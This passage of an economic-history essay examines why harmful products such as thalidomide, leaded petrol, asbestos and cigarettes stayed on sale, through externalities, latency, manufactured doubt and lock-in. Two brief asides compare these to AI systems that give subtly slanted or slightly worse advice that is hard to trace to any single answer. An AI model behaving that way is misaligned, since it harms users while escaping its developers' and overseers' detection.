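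Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to northern and central California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of southern California, but suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the benefits would have had to reach ten counties at once, before inspectors had issued most of the cards in Los Angeles. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation for the fall. Investigators had traced the outbreak mainly to a single egg ranch, and the state had responded with stricter rules for egg producers.

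Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results for scores and revenue, so the finding that diners respond to the cards still stands. It is less certain that the cards prevent illness. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections*, found that after New York City introduced letter grades, its salmonella infections fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state. But a coincidence like the one that misled researchers in Los Angeles could also explain this fall, because the study compared a single city with its surroundings.

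Reputation had some effect on restaurant hygiene before the grade cards. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, much as Akerlof's account of brand names would predict, though franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's good name. The strength of reputation also varied with how many customers were regulars. Grade cards still produced a significant improvement on top of these incentives.

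The way safety information is presented also affects buyers. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores online cut purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to others. A prominent warning cut them by a further 9 per cent, although the scores themselves contained no new information.

### Thalidomide

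The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in October 1957 under the name Contergan. Customers could buy it without a prescription, and the company promoted it as exceptionally safe. Other firms sold it in dozens of countries under different names, including Distaval in Britain. Many women took it in early pregnancy to relieve nausea or help them sleep. By most estimates, it injured more than 10,000 children, many of whom died soon after birth.

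A single dose of thalidomide, taken within a period of about two weeks early in pregnancy, could leave a baby with severely shortened or missing limbs. The injury became visible about eight months later and had previously been so rare that many doctors had never seen a case. In 1961 William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, and Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, independently connected it with the drug. Lenz warned the manufacturer, Grünenthal, in mid-November. Officials pressed the company to withdraw the drug, but it offered to add a warning label instead. It withdrew the drug within days, when a Sunday newspaper reported Lenz's suspicions. The British distributor withdrew its version shortly afterwards.

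Doctors discovered the danger, and officials and a newspaper forced the company to act. The women who had taken the drug could hardly have discovered the danger themselves. When Lenz first asked mothers of affected babies which medicines they had used, only about a fifth mentioned Contergan, but about half said they had taken it when he asked about it by name. Many said they had thought the drug too harmless to mention. Each mother also knew of only one birth, while a specialist could see that several similar cases had occurred close together.

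In the United States, a regulator kept thalidomide off the market. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. She became more suspicious after reading a British doctor's report that long-term users were developing nerve damage. The manufacturer had already given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors for what it called trials, so some American women took the drug, but the FDA counted only 17 affected births.

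Thalidomide was withdrawn quickly compared with leaded petrol, but it stayed on sale in West Germany for four years, even though the daughter of an employee at Grünenthal, its manufacturer, had been born without ears before the launch. She is now considered the first known victim. Canadian pharmacies could still sell the drug until March 1962, and a Japanese company kept its version on the market until that September, months after the German withdrawal had made news.

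### Why people could act on these harms

In all these cases, the harm could appear soon after the purchase. A crash is immediate, food poisoning usually takes hours or days, and thalidomide's effects on a baby were obvious at birth, whereas cancers from asbestos take much longer to appear. But even harm that appears quickly can be hard to trace to a product. Thalidomide also caused numbness and pain in adults who took it regularly, and doctors were reporting this well before anyone noticed the birth defects. Sales continued because many conditions cause numbness, so the company could dispute the link, which was much harder to do with missing limbs.

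Buyers also have to know whom to blame. An airline's name is on its aircraft, but diners with upset stomachs can seldom tell which recent meal was responsible. That may be why dirty restaurants lost no revenue before the cards, even though the harm was quick and there was usually another restaurant nearby. Thalidomide's many brand names similarly made it harder for doctors in one country to recognise a drug that colleagues elsewhere had warned about. Conspicuous AI failures, including some that developers fixed within days, are easy to trace to their maker, but when a chatbot's answer is only slightly slanted, it is hard to single out as the cause of any harm.

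Substitutes made it easier for buyers to act once the evidence was public. Doctors could prescribe other sedatives, and diners could walk to a restaurant with a better grade. Air travellers often had another airline available, but most soon returned to the one whose plane had crashed.

Buyers produced very little of the decisive information. Inspectors scored the kitchens, a television station embarrassed the county into publishing the scores, accident investigators established why aircraft crashed, and doctors identified thalidomide as dangerous. Diners then supplied much of the remaining pressure on restaurants by choosing cleaner ones. Thalidomide's users had no similar role, because by the time most of them learned of the danger, the manufacturer had withdrawn the drug or the harm was done.

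## Why did leaded petrol and asbestos stay on sale for decades?

Leaded petrol is a clear example of an externality because it mostly harmed people who had not bought it. The main obstacle with asbestos was latency, the delay between exposure and visible harm, which lasted decades for its users. Both products had both problems to some degree.

### How lead got into petrol

Early car engines tended to knock, meaning the fuel burned unevenly in the cylinder. Knocking wasted power and kept engineers from building more efficient engines. On 9 December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped it, at a cost of a penny per gallon. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, reports that Thomas Midgley, who led the research, calculated that the company could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn about $36 million a year.

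Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, although doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1922 the US Public Health Service had asked whether the additive might seriously endanger public health, and Midgley had replied that the company had considered the question carefully but had no experimental data.

In October 1924, workers making the lead additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate, some violently, and five died within a week. Kovarik puts the total at 19 or more, counting deaths at two other plants. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales. The Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales in May 1925. By then, motorists had bought about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol.

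The Surgeon General, head of the Public Health Service, held a one-day conference on leaded petrol on 20 May 1925. Everyone agreed that the concentrated additive could kill factory workers, but they disagreed about whether the diluted lead in exhaust would harm the public. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that adding lead to all American petrol would spread about 50,000 tons of it over the country each year, and he wanted proof that this was harmless before sales resumed. Robert Kehoe, a physiologist who advised the manufacturers, promised that the company would stop distribution at once if anybody demonstrated an actual hazard, but he said that nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinions.

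The Surgeon General then appointed a committee of seven experts, who reviewed tests on garage and filling-station workers in Ohio. Their report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, January 1926), found "no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that states regulated it properly. The committee also warned that it had studied few people for a short time, and that longer use might lead to chronic diseases "of a less obvious character". It insisted that the investigation continue, but according to Kovarik, the work lapsed for about 40 years.

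### Why drivers had no reason to refuse it

Leaded petrol gave drivers a better-running engine for about a penny a gallon, while lead from the exhaust ended up in other people's blood. Each driver bears only a tiny fraction of the damage from their own car, as Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) point out in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, an analysis for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

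Some simple algebra shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that a town has *N* people, all of whom drive. Leaded petrol saves each driver *s* a year, and the lead from each car does harm worth *h*, spread evenly over the whole town. A driver who gives it up alone loses *s* and avoids only *h*/*N* of harm, so giving it up alone pays only if

*h* > *Ns*.

If the whole town gives up leaded petrol, each person loses *s* and avoids *h*, so a ban leaves everyone better off whenever *h* > *s*. But self-interested drivers will all keep buying it as long as *h* < *Ns*. With 100,000 people and a saving of $20 a year, the harm per car could reach $2 million a year before a driver had reason to stop.

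A driver who knew exactly what lead does to children would have had the same incentive to buy leaded petrol, so better information alone could not have solved the problem. The expectation that buyers will reject a harmful product assumes that the harm falls on them, but the harm from leaded petrol fell on other people.

Some American drivers kept using leaded petrol even in cars whose pollution controls it could damage. From 1975, most new cars had a catalytic converter, a device that removes several pollutants from the exhaust and that lead destroys. TIME's *FUEL* (1974) reported that two tanks of leaded petrol could ruin a converter, and that carmakers were fitting filler pipes too narrow for the ordinary nozzle. Yet in 1983 the EPA found that drivers had put leaded petrol into 15.5 per cent of the vehicles that needed unleaded. A car with a ruined converter still runs, but it emits about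 six times as much unburned fuel, which other people breathe. In the previous year's survey, the rate of leaded petrol use in these vehicles was 6.2 per cent in areas with compulsory exhaust tests and 15.1 per cent elsewhere.

Many of these drivers may not have saved money overall. Lead corrodes spark plugs and exhaust systems, and Schwartz and colleagues estimated that nearly eliminating it would save about $17 in maintenance for every 10,000 miles. They thought these savings exceeded the extra cost of making unleaded petrol. But the price difference at the pump was three or four times the difference in manufacturing cost, so it could still outweigh the savings. Drivers also saw the price difference every time they filled up, but would not notice that leaded petrol wore out their spark plugs sooner.

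Drivers did respond to prices. Borenstein (1993), in *Price Incentives for Fuel Switching*, used data from 48 states to estimate that an extra tax of five cents a gallon might have ended leaded petrol two years sooner. A ten-cent tax might have almost eliminated it by 1987, when in fact it still made up more than a fifth of supply. Such a tax makes drivers pay for some of the harm they cause.

### Kehoe's rule and Patterson's measurements

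Kehoe became the Ethyl Corporation's medical director and ran a lead-industry-funded laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. For about four decades he dominated research on the subject. He held that lead occurs naturally in the body, that the body can cope with it, and that it does no harm below a threshold. He put the threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, and said the public was far below it.

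Kehoe's demand that critics first prove harm is reasonable only if somebody independent is looking for that harm. His sponsors paid for most of the research, and the Public Health Service had neither the authority to ban the additive nor the money for a long investigation. The cigarette industry later used uncertainty about harm in a similar way.

His rule had another weakness, already visible in 1925. Kehoe told the conference that workers who handled leaded petrol had no more lead in their excreta than people with no known exposure, so he considered the amounts unimportant. Aub and David Edsall, also of Harvard, rarely found any lead in healthy people and suspected a technical error. Howard Haggard of Yale thought the comparison group must have been exposed to lead as well. If everyone has absorbed some of a poison, comparing users with non-users will show little difference, however harmful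 the poison is.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, found a way round this by accident. He was measuring lead in meteorites to date the Earth, but lead from the air, his clothes and his hair kept getting into the samples. After building a much cleaner laboratory, he realised that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level. In 1965 he published an estimate that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, a recent review, puts the increase at between 100 and 2,600 times, depending on the place, when leaded petrol use was at its peak.

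When Kehoe reviewed Patterson's article for the journal, he called Patterson woefully ignorant but recommended publication so that others could demolish the article's conclusions. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job. Ice cores and deep-sea sediments later confirmed his findings. Their deeper layers had formed before industry began releasing lead on a large scale, so they provided the unexposed comparison group that no longer existed among living people.

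### The catalytic converter and the phase-down

Leaded petrol began to disappear in the United States largely because it damaged catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut three exhaust pollutants, none of them lead, by 90 per cent. GM preferred to meet the requirement with catalytic converters, so the EPA ordered larger filling stations to offer unleaded petrol from July 1974. GM no longer earned money from the lead additive because it had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962.

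The EPA also issued a rule to reduce lead to protect health. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, an insider's account, recalls that the agency did not rely on a 1972 National Research Council report on airborne lead because several contributors had ties to the oil and lead-additive industries. Those industries cited the report as evidence that lead posed no health concern. The Ethyl Corporation sued, and a three-judge panel struck down the rule in 1974. The full appeals court reversed that decision in 1976, holding that the law was precautionary and that the EPA could act without proof of actual harm. The ruling rejected the standard Kehoe had set half a century earlier.

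Stronger evidence soon followed. Joseph Annest and colleagues found that between 1976 and 1980 the lead in American petrol fell by 50 per cent and the lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence*. Blood lead also rose every summer, when people drove more. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that about half of the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s had come from petrol.

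Even then, buyers gave up leaded petrol more slowly than regulators had hoped. EPA (1985) expected 67 per cent more lead use in 1988 than it had forecast three years earlier, partly because so many drivers were putting leaded petrol in cars that required unleaded. Schwartz and colleagues expected leaded petrol to stay at or above 20 per cent of all petrol without a new rule. The EPA therefore cut the lead limit from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.10 by January 1986, and selling leaded petrol for road vehicles became illegal in the United States in 1996. According to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries still used it in 2002. Algeria was the last to stop selling it for cars, in July 2021. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

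### How much damage it did

UNEP estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45 trillion each year. These figures come from statistical models, because lead raises blood pressure slightly in a very large number of people and doctors cannot tell which heart attacks it caused.

The damage to children is better established. In the mid-1970s, American children under six had an average of 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. That was well below Kehoe's threshold of 60 but more than four times the 3.5 at which US health officials now recommend follow-up. By 1996 the average had fallen to 3.6. Michael McFarland, Mathew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead, much of it from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or between two and three points per person.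 No parent could notice a loss of that size in their own child, even though it is important across a population.

Removing the lead was cheap by comparison. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that the new limit on lead would cost refiners $608 million in 1986 and bring benefits of about $1.9 billion, or $7.8 billion if the evidence on blood pressure held up.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a group of minerals with fibres that resist heat and fire. Manufacturers put it into insulation, cement, brakes and floor tiles, and it worked well in all of them. Breathing the fibres can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that is otherwise very rare.

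In 1930 Edward Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, and Charles Price, an engineer, reported to the British government that they had found lung scarring in 95 of 363 asbestos textile workers. None of the 89 people who had worked with asbestos for less than five years had it, but 17 of the 21 with at least twenty years' exposure did. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered factory workers and not the much larger number of people who later installed or removed asbestos.

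Some manufacturers preferred that people not hear about such findings. In 1935 the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, an American brake-lining company, wrote to a lawyer at its competitor Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Evidence about cancer accumulated more slowly. In 1955 Richard Doll found 11 lung cancer deaths among 113 men who had worked at a British asbestos factory for at least twenty years. He would have expected about one.

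In 1964, Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, and his colleagues published the study that made the danger of asbestos widely known. They used union records to identify 632 insulation workers who were members at the end of 1942, then traced what happened to them over the next twenty years. Cancer of the lung or its lining killed 45 of the men, compared with an expected 6.6. Four died of mesothelioma. The union list was essential because it included men who had since left the trade or died, and a study of only those still at work would have missed most of the victims.

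### How latency defeats experience

Mesothelioma typically appears 30 to 40 years after exposure to asbestos. Insulation workers handled the material daily and had every reason to care whether its dust was harmful. But they breathed it for years and felt well, so they concluded that it was safe.

Clarence Borel, for example, installed insulation in Texas from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He testified that he and his colleagues had discussed whether the dust might be dangerous, and had told one another that it dissolved in the lungs. By the time he learned otherwise, it was too late to protect himself.

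Workers could not easily learn from older colleagues either. Those who fell ill had often retired or moved to other jobs, so the people still at work were disproportionately healthy. Many of the sick had also smoked or worked with other dusty materials, which made the cause of their illness harder to identify.

Latency also makes a growing problem look small. If use of a product grows by a fraction *g* each year and the illness takes *L* years to appear, current exposure exceeds the exposure that caused today's illnesses by a factor of

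(1 + *g*)ᴸ.

If exposure grows by 5 per cent a year and the illness takes 30 years to appear, then for each case that doctors see this year, about 4.3 will eventually follow from this year's exposure. People also continue to fall ill long after the product is gone. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, yet mesothelioma still killed about 2,500 people a year there during the 2010s.

The sellers' incentives weaken for the same reason. In the reputation model, a firm stays honest because it fears losing future profit. If it values next year's profit at 0.9 of this year's, it values profit 30 years away at 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent of this year's. Even a firm certain to lose all its customers in 30 years would give up very little today to prevent it. The managers making that decision will probably also have retired by then.

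For asbestos, the first premise to fail was that buyers can detect the harm. The premise that the harm falls on the buyer also partly failed, because builders and shipyards bought most of the insulation while their workers breathed the dust. In 1965 Muriel Newhouse and Hilda Thompson found mesothelioma in London women whose only known exposure came from living with an asbestos worker, and in people who had lived near an asbestos factory.

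### How the United States stopped using asbestos

American asbestos consumption peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1973. That year a federal appeals court upheld an award to Borel's widow against manufacturers that had failed to warn him. Tens of thousands of lawsuits followed, and Johns-Manville, the largest producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Workplace regulators set increasingly strict dust limits over the same period. By 1989 consumption had fallen by more than 90 per cent, so lawsuits and regulation had ended most asbestos use before the government tried to ban it. Customers had good reason to switch to substitutes by then, much of it created by the courts.

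In 1989 the EPA issued a rule to phase out nearly all the remaining uses of asbestos. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned most of it in 1991, mainly because the EPA had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to reduce the risk. Congress removed that requirement in 2016. In 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only kind that American companies still imported. Chlorine manufacturers, which use it in filters, have five to twelve years to replace it.

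The EPA announced in 2025 that it would reconsider this rule but dropped the plan three weeks later, according to E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*. Chemical companies' trade associations had asked the Fifth Circuit to overturn parts of the rule, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups argued that it was too weak. ADAO (2026), a campaign group among the challengers, reports that a government lawyer said at the hearing that it was unclear when the EPA could ever ban a chemical if it could not ban asbestos.

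On 19 November 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Engelhardt (2026), writing for the court, dismissed every challenge to the EPA's asbestos ban because no challenger had shown a right to sue. The ban remains in force, but the court did not decide whether it was lawful, and another panel of the same court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that this is the first asbestos ban under the federal chemicals law to survive an appeal. The ban does not deal with asbestos already in buildings.

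The delay between asbestos exposure and illness made it harder for the public health groups to succeed in court, much as it had made it harder for people to learn of the danger at work. Firefighters cited data showing that they develop mesothelioma at twice the usual rate, but the judges considered their increased risk too speculative to count as an injury. People who are already ill can sue, but a ban would come too late to protect them.

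### How much was knowable at the time?

Historians disagree about when the sellers should have known that their products were dangerous. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, showed that experts were already arguing about leaded petrol in the 1920s, although many later researchers believed the controversy had begun in the 1970s. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 speech by Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, who warned that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

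Kovarik criticises Rosner and Markowitz for accepting that the car industry needed lead. Blending 10 to 20 per cent alcohol into petrol could prevent knocking, and in 1925 a Standard Oil executive privately told GM's head of research that petrol blended with benzene was as good as leaded petrol or better. Kovarik is right that the industry had alternatives when it publicly claimed to have none. But Schwartz and colleagues found in 1985 that every substitute still cost refiners more than lead, so drivers who compared only price and performance would probably have chosen leaded petrol.

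The committee of 1926 could have measured lead in the air, even though it could not have known about small losses of IQ, which researchers learned to measure much later. One member estimated that traffic would add about 0.02 micrograms of lead to each cubic metre of air, relying on a company test that suggested most of the lead stayed in the engine. A survey of three cities in 1961 found between 1.4 and 25 micrograms, or 70 to 1,250 times the estimate. The test was short, and much less traffic used leaded petrol in 1926, but repeated measurements of the air would have revealed the error long before 1961.

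The dispute over asbestos is similar. Geoffrey Tweedale used the archives of Turner & Newall, Britain's largest asbestos company, to argue that its managers knew of the danger and neglected it. Peter Bartrip, who studied the same company, replied that it had mostly followed the medical knowledge and regulations of its time. Rachel Maines adds that asbestos saved many people from fires, so using it was more reasonable than it now appears. The 1935 letter is hard to reconcile with simple ignorance, but it concerns asbestosis, and the evidence on cancer was much weaker before Doll's study.

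The length of the delay depends on which evidence one counts as the first that was credible.

| Product and first credible evidence | Years until US removal | Years until worldwide removal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, from the 1925 conference | 71 | 96 |
| Leaded petrol, from Patterson's 1965 article | 31 | 56 |
| Asbestos, from the 1930 British report | 94 | Still on sale |
| Asbestos, from Selikoff's 1964 study | 60 | Still on sale |

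The American figures for asbestos overstate how long it remained common, since most use had ended by 1989. But that was still 25 years after Selikoff's study and almost 60 years after the British report.

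## How did manufactured doubt and lock-in protect cigarettes and social media?

Smokers themselves suffer most of the harm from cigarettes, and American newspapers were reporting the danger by the early 1950s. Yet cigarette consumption rose for another ten years, and its decline since then has taken more than half a century. Cigarette companies slowed the decline by manufacturing doubt about the evidence, and nicotine made it hard for smokers to quit once they were convinced. People find it hard to leave social media mainly because their friends are still on it.

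### What scientists knew by 1954

In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, published studies comparing the smoking habits of people with and without lung cancer. Doll and Hill matched 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men in hospital for other reasons. Only 2 of the cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. *Maintaining momentum*, a recent history of lung cancer in the United States, counts theirs among the landmark studies.

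More evidence followed quickly, as the Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) recounts. In 1953 Wynder and his colleagues produced tumours in mice with condensed cigarette smoke. The next year the American Cancer Society announced that among 180,000 older men, heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar nonsmokers.

Lung cancer, like the cancers from asbestos, usually takes decades to appear, so smokers had to rely on researchers to learn of the danger. If tobacco companies could weaken trust in that research, smokers would have no other warning.

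### How the industry manufactured doubt

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired John Hill, of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million readers, according to *Jan. 4, 1954*, a document in the online archive of industry papers. In the advertisement, the companies said they believed their products were not injurious to health. They also promised to help pay for research, and they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, to do so.

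Hill preferred to take control of the science, according to an extract published by History News Network. He thought it would be short-sighted to attack individual researchers or simply insist that cigarettes were safe. His staff looked for scientists who already doubted the link with cancer, distrusted statistical methods or had another theory of what caused the disease.

The committee then paid for research, much of it genuine and some of it excellent, on questions other than whether cigarettes kill people. The Stanford historian Robert Proctor (2014), in *Cigarette Disinformation*, describes this research as meant to distract from the hazards of smoking, and counts ten Nobel prizes among its results. Even a true finding about heredity or air pollution can help a cigarette company by pointing to another possible cause of disease. In 1978, for example, Theodore Sterling, a mathematician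 whom Trinity College's *Fake News* lists among the industry's recruits, published "Does Smoking Kill Workers or Working Kill Smokers?" *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of internal papers from the manufacturer Brown & Williamson, shows that company lawyers helped select research projects.

Meanwhile the industry demanded proof that nobody could supply. The committee's scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, argued that statistics could not establish a cause without a detailed understanding of how cancer develops, which no one had in the 1950s. Other sceptics asked for a randomised trial, which would have required researchers to make half of a group, chosen by lot, smoke for decades and then count the deaths.

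This demand was effective because it contained a reasonable point. People choose whether to smoke, so smokers might differ from non-smokers in some other way that causes cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who also advised the British tobacco industry, suggested that a gene might cause both the cancer and the wish to smoke. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues worked out what such a hidden factor would have to look like. Suppose that it multiplies the risk of cancer by *r*, that a share *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers have it, and that smoking itself does nothing. Smokers' risk relative to non-smokers' is then

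(1 + *p*₁(*r* − 1)) / (1 + *p*₀(*r* − 1)),

which is always less than *p*₁/*p*₀, however large *r* is. If smokers have nine times the risk, the hidden factor must be more than nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found anything like it. Cornfield and his colleagues added that if the product had been new, with no large industry behind it and no hundreds of millions of addicted users, people would generally have regarded the evidence as "beyond dispute".

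*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how the companies also fostered a public debate and persuaded journalists that responsible reporting meant presenting both sides. An extract in LitCharts' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee Quotes in Merchants of Doubt* mentions pamphlets for doctors, politicians and the press, and polls to check whether the message was working. One booklet went to 176,800 doctors.

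Someone at Brown & Williamson described the strategy in a 1969 memo, which SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces. "Doubt is our product," the writer explained, because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. A controversy is enough to protect cigarettes, because it gives smokers an excuse to keep smoking until scientists agree.

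Advertising money probably also helped protect cigarettes. One study found that magazines carrying an average amount of cigarette advertising were 38 per cent less likely to run stories about smoking and health than magazines carrying none. However, editors who accept cigarette advertising may differ from other editors in ways that also affect their coverage.

Manufacturing doubt, like Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol, suits any harm that shows up only in statistics. Subtle misalignment in an AI system would often show up this way. For instance, the system might give bad advice slightly more often across a million conversations, but nobody could identify any single answer as the result of the flaw.

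### The 1964 report and the 2006 ruling

By the early 1960s the US government wanted a verdict on smoking that the industry could not easily call biased. Surgeon General Luther Terry listed about 150 scientists and let several organisations, including the industry's Tobacco Institute, strike out any name for any reason. He also excluded everyone who had already taken a public position. The ten he appointed reviewed the existing research and reported in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

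They found that smokers in seven long-term studies died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a later analysis of their reasoning, describes two American Tobacco Company studies that they rejected. The company had compared its own workers, many of them heavy smokers, with the general population and found no extra deaths. But people still at work tend to be healthier than average, as in the asbestos trades, so the comparison could easily hide the harm from smoking.

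Congress responded in 1965 by requiring cigarette packets to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The same law barred the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising, for four years from taking new action against cigarette advertisements. Observers at the time thought the industry had accepted a weak label in exchange for the delay.

A court did not rule on the campaign as a whole until 17 August 2006, when Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had committed civil fraud and racketeering by conspiring for decades to deceive the public. The US Justice Department had sued them in 1999, and the trial lasted nine months. In her 1,653-page opinion, Kessler wrote that the defendants had known many of the facts for at least 50 years and denied them "with enormous skill and sophistication" (quoted in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2016).

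The penalties were mild by comparison. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* called the decision a largely moral victory, because an earlier appeal ruling had prevented Kessler from making the companies give up past profits. She ordered them to stop describing cigarettes as "light" or "low tar", to keep their internal documents public and to publish corrections. Higher courts upheld most of her order, but the companies argued over the wording of the corrections for so long that the first did not appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017, almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

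### How much was doubt and how much was addiction?

American cigarette consumption dipped in 1953 and 1954, when the first cancer findings made the news. It then rose to a peak of about 4,400 cigarettes per adult per year in the early 1960s, more than a decade after the studies of 1950. Consumption fell every year from 1973, and by 2012 it was about 1,200, roughly three-quarters below its peak fifty years earlier.

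Opinion polls suggest that doubt mattered a great deal at first. In 1954, 83 per cent of Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 41 per cent believed it. In 1966, after the Surgeon General's report, only 40 per cent called smoking a major cause. More than 60 per cent of smokers agreed that year that the link was "not yet proved" because it rested only on statistics, which was almost exactly Little's argument. By the 1990s, 90 per cent of Americans accepted that smoking causes lung cancer, so doubt about cancer can explain very little of the smoking since then.

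Nicotine affects doctors like anyone else, but they were better placed to judge the research. About 60 per cent of American doctors smoked in 1949 and 30 per cent in 1964, while the rest of the country was smoking more. By 2006–2007 only about 2 per cent did. Doctors differ from other people in many other ways, such as having colleagues who disapprove of smoking and patients who die of it. Still, their smoking halved in 15 years, which shows that addiction alone did not keep cigarette consumption rising until the 1960s.

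Free airtime for anti-smoking messages had a smaller effect. Between 1967 and 1970 the government made American television networks carry these messages to balance cigarette commercials, and consumption fell about 5 per cent, from 4,197 cigarettes per adult in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970. When Congress banned cigarette commercials from the air, the networks no longer had to run the anti-smoking messages, and consumption rose again for a while.

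Addiction explains much more of what happened later. A US government survey in 2015 found that over half of adult smokers had tried to quit in the previous year, and that only about 7 per cent had recently succeeded. The two explanations also overlap, because the companies spread doubt about addiction too. Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote privately in 1963 that nicotine was addictive, yet the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress in 1994 that they believed it was not. In one of the corrections that Kessler ordered, reproduced by Public Citizen, the companies admit that they designed cigarettes with enough nicotine to keep people addicted. The effects of doubt can also outlast the doubt itself. A teenager who started in 1960 because the experts seemed divided could be fully convinced of the danger by 1990 and still unable to stop.

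Some scholars think historians have given the campaign too much weight. The economist Kip Viscusi surveyed Americans in 1985 and found that they put a smoker's chance of getting lung cancer at about 43 per cent, several times the true figure. Smokers gave lower estimates than other people but still overestimated the risk. On this view, they knew the danger and smoked because they liked it. The psychologist Paul Slovic replied that young smokers expected to stop before smoking harmed them, so a high estimate for smokers in general is weak evidence of what people expected for themselves. Viscusi's survey is a good reason not to blame doubt for smoking in the 1980s, but it isn't evidence about the 1950s, because it took place more than thirty years after the campaign began, when most Americans already accepted the link.

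Proctor has testified against tobacco companies and wants governments to abolish cigarettes, and one reviewer called his main book on the subject advocacy history. But the central facts do not depend on his account, because the companies' own papers record them and Kessler reached similar conclusions after hearing both sides.

Smokers may have been the most willing audience for manufactured doubt. A 1950s survey found that better-educated non-smokers were more likely to accept the link between smoking and disease, while better-educated smokers were more likely to be sceptical. People who enjoy a habit, or cannot give it up, have a reason to look for flaws in the evidence against it, and educated people are better at finding them.

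### Switching costs, network effects and the QWERTY keyboard

Buyers can also stay with a worse product without being deceived or addicted. A switching cost is the money, time or effort it takes to change products. A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it, as a telephone does. Together, switching costs and network effects can produce lock-in.

Suppose that a new product is better by *g* for each user, that learning it takes effort equivalent to *s*, and that anyone who switches alone also loses *b* in contact or compatibility with those who stay. A person gains by switching alone only if *g* > *s* + *b*, but everyone gains by switching together if *g* > *s*. When *g* is between *s* and *s* + *b*, nobody will switch first, even though they would all benefit if everyone switched. With *g* = 30, *s* = 10 and *b* = 50, a person who switches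 alone loses 30, but each person gains 20 if they all switch. If *g* is less than *s*, people are right to stay with the worse product, because even switching together would leave them worse off.

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that it became standard through historical accident. Its designers in the 1870s had arranged the letters partly to stop the typewriter's metal arms from jamming. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout, so the standard outlasted the jamming problem. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

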